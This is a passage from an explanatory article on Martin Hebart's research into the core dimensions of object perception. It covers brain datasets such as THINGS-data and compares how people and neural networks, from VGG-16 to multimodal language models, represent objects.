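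*Core dimensions of human material perception* applies the same approach to photographs of materials and reports 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive", from 1.8 million judgements. But in all these studies, people compare three things and choose one, so the results cannot show whether people rely on the same dimensions when they use an object, search for it or remember it.

### From judgements to brain activity

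THINGS-data also includes brain recordings. Three people viewed 8,740 images of 720 objects in an fMRI scanner, and four others viewed 22,448 images covering all 1,854 objects during MEG. Each person took part in 12 main sessions. They had to report occasional computer-generated pictures of unrecognisable objects, a task meant to keep their attention.

The wide range of objects helped the team check earlier results. They confirmed the known layout of brain areas that respond more strongly to living or non-living things. They also found that parts of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, respond more strongly to large objects. Earlier studies had not reported this, possibly because they used a smaller range of sizes. In the MEG data, brain activity began to reflect people's similarity judgements within 80 to 100 milliseconds of a picture appearing.

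Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024), in *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, used the 66 dimensions to predict the fMRI responses, which is the reverse of decoding. They first adapted CLIP, a neural network, to estimate each individual picture's scores on the dimensions. For every voxel, they then found 66 weights, one per dimension, and predicted its response as the weighted sum of a picture's scores. They tested the predictions on sessions they had left out. The weights show how each dimension contributes after accounting for the others, though this is less certain where dimensions overlap, as some of these do.

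The dimensions predicted activity throughout the visual system, including the early areas that process simple features. An earlier comparison of overall similarity patterns in THINGS-data had found a match mostly in higher areas. Regions that respond most strongly to faces had high weights on only a few dimensions, such as "head-related" and "animal-related", while early visual areas responded to a broader mixture.

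The researchers also compared the dimensions with a model based on 52 categories, such as animals, food and vehicles. To keep the comparison fair, they used only the 30 dimensions that best matched those categories. In higher visual areas, the two models shared a median of 19% of the explainable variation in responses. The dimensions uniquely explained a further 10%, and the categories 2%.

In the Max Planck Society's *People think in many dimensions at a time* (2024), Hebart calls recognition and categorisation "important goals of our vision, but by no means the only ones". The results support this view. Contier and colleagues see a brain area that responds most strongly to faces as a special case of a more general system, in which each region responds to some combination of dimensions.

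The comparison is weaker evidence against the importance of categories. The models overlapped in much of what they explained, and several dimensions, such as "animal-related", are close to being graded categories. The dimensions also had an advantage in the test because they included visual properties such as colour, and CLIP had estimated their values for each picture, whereas most category labels were the same for every picture of an object. The study also does not show that the brain uses this activity to guide behaviour, a question the authors leave to future work.

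Only three people were scanned, and each served as a separate test of the findings. Most of the maps were similar across all three and in an independent fMRI dataset, although a few dimensions, including "hobby-related", did not replicate well. Three people are enough to show that a pattern is reliable within individuals, but not how common exceptions are in the population. The dimensions came from other people's judgements, so the study could not test whether each person's brain activity matched their own way of comparing objects.

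### Newer brain datasets

Other researchers have reused parts of THINGS. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* uses 190 of its concepts to study brain responses with EEG. A larger dataset comes from a collaboration with the Courtois Project on Neural Modelling, which records hundreds of hours of fMRI from a few people as they watch films, play video games and do other tasks. *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* (St-Laurent, Pinsard and colleagues, 2025) describes how four of the project's participants each saw about 4,000 THINGS images from 720 categories over 33 to 36 sessions. Hebart is the last author, so the dataset partly extends his own programme.

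COREDIM, Hebart's ERC-funded project, goes beyond the THINGS images. To approximate the range of things people see, Roth and Hebart (2025) filtered LAION-2B, a huge collection of web images, down to 120 million natural photographs. The team then selected about 30,000 images to represent that collection, according to *Uncovering the core dimensions of visual object representations*, an interim report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. By the end of 2024, they had collected data from more than 40 scanning sessions per participant, compared with 12 main sessions in THINGS-data.

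In COREDIM, Hebart's team plans to look for dimensions directly in brain responses instead of starting from people's judgements. They also want to separate what people see from what they know about an object, using rapid similarity judgements, unrecognisable images and comparisons with other primates. So far, the team concludes that higher visual areas probably combine both forms of organisation, with categories arising from several overlapping dimensions. According to the interim report, the project's datasets have been or will be made public, but the new brain scans do not appear to have been released yet.

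## Comparing how people and neural networks represent objects

The odd-one-out task only requires choosing one of three pictures, so researchers can also give it to a neural network. Hebart's group used the task to compare people and networks one dimension at a time.

Such comparisons measure representational alignment, the degree to which two systems represent the same things in the same way. This differs from value alignment, which means building an AI system that acts in line with human values. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) discusses both and suggests that more human-like representations might help with value alignment. But neither kind of alignment guarantees the other. For example, a network that groups animals as people do may have no goals at all. Similar behaviour does not prove similar representations either, just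 as two sorting programs can produce the same list by different steps.

### What a single correlation leaves out

Researchers often measure representational alignment with representational similarity analysis (RSA). They show two systems the same pictures and, for each system, make a table of how similarly it represents each pair of pictures. They then correlate the two tables. Because RSA compares only the tables, it works even for systems as different as a brain region and a layer of a network.

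Suppose people group pictures by whether they show animals, while a network groups them by colour. The pictures show a white sheep, a white swan, a black car and a black boot. Both systems put the sheep with the swan and the car with the boot, so their tables match and the correlation is 1. If the researcher adds a black cat, people put it with the animals and the network puts it with the car and the boot. The correlation drops to about 0.17, but the researcher cannot tell from that number that colour is the reason.

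Hebart objects to relying on RSA because it measures how much two systems agree, but not what they agree on. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026; Hebart is last author) gives the example of a system that represents a dog as more similar to a cow than to a car. The reason could be that dogs and cows are alive or natural, or it could be their size or shape. As with decoding, the researcher has to think of each explanation before testing it.

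### Applying the odd-one-out task to a network

*Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) took a different approach with VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Hebart was again the last author, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025.

VGG-16 cannot follow an instruction to pick the odd one out, so the team derived its choices from the network's activity. They recorded the 4,096 numbers that each picture produced in the penultimate layer, the last step before the network classifies the object. For any three pictures, they treated the pair with the highest dot product as the network's choice of most similar.

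They repeated this for 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 THINGS images, 13 for each of the 1,854 objects. For the human choices, they used the 4.7 million judgements in THINGS-data. They then ran VICE, the Bayesian version of Hebart's model, on each set of choices. This gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

Many of the network's dimensions looked familiar, such as "food-related", "round" and "green". The similarity tables rebuilt from the human and network dimensions correlated moderately, at 0.55. The team then paired each human dimension with its most strongly correlated network dimension. The best pairs correlated at about 0.80, and the correlations declined gradually across the rest. It took 40 network dimensions to account for 95% of the overall agreement, so the agreement did not come from just a few good matches.

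### The visual bias

Two experts classified each dimension as mainly visual, mainly semantic (related to meaning), mixed or unclear. They did not know whether a dimension came from people or from a network. They agreed about 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the disagreements.

Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while VGG-16 had a much larger share of visual and mixed ones. Mahner and colleagues call this difference a visual bias. They also found it in four other networks, including CLIP, which learned to match images with written descriptions. Within VGG-16, the bias was strongest in the early layers and weakest in the penultimate one.

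To see how much each dimension affected the choices, the team removed one at a time from the model and measured how much the predicted choice changed for each of 10 million triplets. The most influential dimension was usually semantic for people, and more often visual or mixed for VGG-16. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions.

Dimensions with similar names could also differ in content. The researchers first checked the network's dimensions with three standard tests:

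- They marked the parts of each image that most affected its score on a dimension.
- They used an image generator to create pictures with very high scores.
- They changed one property of a picture, for example by turning a white toilet black, and checked whether the relevant scores rose or fell as expected.

The results of the three tests mostly fitted the names people had given the dimensions, including "animal". But some animal pictures scored high on the human "animal" dimension and very low on the network's. Cages, mesh and natural objects that were not animals also scored high on the network's dimension. Cages and mesh may have scored high because they often appear in photographs of captive animals, but the study did not test this. The three tests had shown that the network's dimension responded to animals, but not that it responded to every animal or only to animals.

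The visual bias applies to similarity judgements. People may rely more on visual properties when they recognise an object at a glance, and the authors leave open whether human recognition has a similar bias.

### Which dimensions recur across networks?

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 162 models that differed in their internal design, their training images and the tasks they had learned. Hebart was again the last author. For each model, the team calculated the similarities between 22,248 THINGS images and broke them down into 50 dimensions, which gave 8,100 dimensions across all the models.

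They then gave each dimension a universality score, which measures how consistently it reappears in other models. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compare the dimension's scores across all the images with those of every dimension in a second model. The measure is the squared cosine, which is 1 if the two lists of scores are proportional and 0 if no image has a score above zero on both.
2. Pair the two models' dimensions one to one, so that the total agreement is as high as possible.
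3. Repeat this for the other 160 models and average the dimension's agreement with its partners.
4. Correct for chance by shuffling the images, so that 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means a perfect match in every model.

The most universal dimension scored 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model typically agreed with each other at only 0.84, so 0.54 is 64% of a realistic maximum.

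The researchers recruited online participants to label 1,059 representative dimensions. Each participant saw the 64 images with the highest scores on a dimension and judged whether they shared a concept (semantic), a visual appearance (visual), both (mixed) or neither. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% were semantic or mixed. Only 4% were neither semantic nor visual, compared with 78% of the least universal dimensions.

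The team had much less success explaining why some models had more universal dimensions than others. They found no reliable effect of a model's size, its accuracy at naming objects, its general design, or whether it had learned from the smaller or larger version of ImageNet. The training task mattered in one group of 23 otherwise identical networks, where those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions. But all the networks in that group scored well below the typical model in the full set.

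Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality, but some of their comparisons were too small to rule out an effect. For example, their test of whether learning from captions makes a difference included only nine models. The estimated effect was fairly large but not statistically significant.

Universality was more closely related to biological vision. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted neural activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area (a correlation of 0.74), and people's odd-one-out choices (0.76). When the team split each model's dimensions by universality, the more universal half predicted 42% of people's choices and the less universal half 37%. The noise ceiling was about 68%, so even the more universal half left much of people's behaviour on the task unexplained.

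### Do the two studies conflict?

The VGG-16 study found that networks rely too heavily on visual properties, while the universality study found that the dimensions networks share are mostly conceptual. Both findings can be true because the VGG-16 study compared all of a network's dimensions with those of people, whereas the universality study sorted dimensions by how often they recurred and did not include ratings of people's dimensions.

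The studies also grouped mixed dimensions differently. The first took a large share of mixed dimensions as evidence that a network differed from people, while the second included mixed dimensions in the 80% that supported a conceptual interpretation. That figure therefore does not show that universal dimensions are as semantic as human ones.

Universal dimensions are also no more important than others within each model. When the researchers removed a dimension and measured how much worse they could reconstruct the model's similarities, the loss was almost unrelated to how universal the dimension was (a correlation of 0.01). A network may therefore share conceptual dimensions with many others even though much of its overall similarity structure depends on dimensions that few of them have.

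This does not fully reconcile the studies. In the second, most model-specific dimensions were uninterpretable, and the share of visual dimensions was about the same at every level of universality. In the first, the raters called only about 9% of VGG-16's dimensions unclear. Different raters and methods may explain the gap. Experts from the laboratory may find a pattern where online participants see none, and the first study used the version of its model whose dimensions were most reproducible. To settle the question, the same people would need to rate human, universal and model-specific dimensions without knowing which were which.

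### A general method for finding dimensions

VICE works only with odd-one-out choices, so researchers who have another kind of data must convert it first. Similarity-Based Representation Factorization (SRF) starts from any table of non-negative similarities, including ones based on brain recordings or word associations. Like Hebart's earlier model, SRF gives each item non-negative scores, but it fits them to the similarity table instead of to individual choices. To choose the number of dimensions, researchers hide some similarities and see which number lets SRF predict them best.

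The method can also work with very incomplete data. In a large set of word associations, only 1.27% of word pairs had a positive link, but the dimensions still predicted separate ratings of the words, such as how pleasant they were.

In simulations, SRF detected real properties in noisier data than RSA could. RSA compares a property such as size with the whole similarity table, where other properties can obscure it. SRF separates the dimensions first. However, the researchers gave SRF the correct number of dimensions and built the simulated tables the way the method assumes, so its advantage could be smaller with real data.

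### Newer models and more human-like training

One objection to the finding of a visual bias is that VGG-16 dates from 2014. The four additional networks help to answer this, but the bias was smaller in CLIP than in VGG-16, which suggests that it depends on training and that learning from language or more varied data may reduce it. Another possible weakness is that all the raters belonged to the laboratory. However, they rated the dimensions blind, and a separate analysis based on word meanings largely reproduced their distinction between visual and semantic dimensions. Using outside raters would still be a stronger test.

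Neither study included the leading multimodal models of 2026, which work with both images and text. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected odd-one-out judgements from the text-only ChatGPT-3.5 and from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, an earlier multimodal model. Their paper, *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, appeared in the same 2025 issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence* as the VGG-16 study. According to a summary in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the team found 66 dimensions for each model. These corresponded closely to human dimensions and to activity in brain areas that respond to faces and places. Xinhua (2025) reported that the multimodal models matched people's choices better.

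These results suggest that the visual bias may not apply to AI in general. But ChatGPT-3.5 received no photographs, so it could not have relied on their appearance, and its result is little evidence of how networks process images. A network can also agree closely with people overall and still differ from them in ways like those found in VGG-16's "animal" dimension.

Some newer models still predict people's choices only moderately well. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested open models from the Qwen and Gemma families on THINGS judgements. The models matched 52–57% of human choices when they reasoned step by step, but the Qwen3-VL models matched only 37–41% when they had to answer immediately. Training the models on written explanations based on Hebart's 66 dimensions raised the match to 56–59%. Naming the relevant dimension in the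 prompt did not have the same effect, and it made the smallest model less accurate. These are mostly overall scores, so they do not show whether the remaining errors come from a visual bias.

A low overall score can also make two systems seem more different than they are. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* that people and models may use the same dimensions but weight them differently. They asked several multimodal models to rate the similarity of rock photographs. From GPT-4o's ratings, they recovered dimensions that closely matched human ones for lightness, grain size and shininess. This supports Hebart's case for comparing individual dimensions, but the study does not test the visual bias because the task was explicitly about visual similarity.

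In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that as networks approached or exceeded human accuracy, their alignment with primate vision levelled off and sometimes declined.

Researchers can also train networks directly to be more like people, as they did with AligNet, published in *Nature* in November 2025. As MPI CBS's *When AI “thinks” like us* (2025) explains, they first trained a "teacher" model to imitate human similarity judgements, then used it to label a large set of images and adjusted existing networks to match those labels. Muttenthaler led the work, and Hebart is not one of the authors.

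The adjusted networks agreed better with people's judgements, especially about broad categories, and also improved on other image tasks. In one test, they matched the majority's choice more often than participants agreed with one another (89.21%), according to *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024). This is possible because individuals often depart from the majority. The universality study included nine models trained in this way to be more human-like, and the dimensions of eight of them became more universal.

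AligNet still gives each picture a fixed representation, whereas people's judgements change with context. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) give the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. When people also saw a deer, they chose the canoe as the odd one out, but a model that ignored the deer chose the dog. Taking context into account improved the accuracy of odd-one-out predictions by up to 15%, including for networks already trained with AligNet.

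### Hebart's public statements about AI

Hebart's public comments on AI mostly concern what researchers can learn about networks and people by comparing them. In MPI CBS's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way* (2025), a press release on the VGG-16 study, he recalled that the network's dimensions had first looked very similar to human ones, but that the team noticed "important differences" when they compared them more closely. He said the method could help improve AI and offer "valuable insights into human cognition".

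In the same release, Mahner made a stronger remark, saying that AI systems may behave like people and yet "think and make decisions in entirely different ways", and that this affects how far people can trust them. The study supports the point about different strategies, at least for the networks it tested, but it did not measure whether those strategies make a system less reliable.

A year earlier, Katja Seeliger and Hebart had discussed similar comparisons in *What comparing deep neural networks can teach us about human vision* (2024), a commentary on another group's fMRI study of what makes networks resemble the human visual system.

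Hebart makes no individual statement on AI risk or regulation in these publications. The closest is a short passage in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, which he wrote with 32 co-authors. They warn that more human-like representations could make it harder to tell a model's output from a person's. They also say that developers need to consider which people a system should resemble, since that choice could introduce biases.
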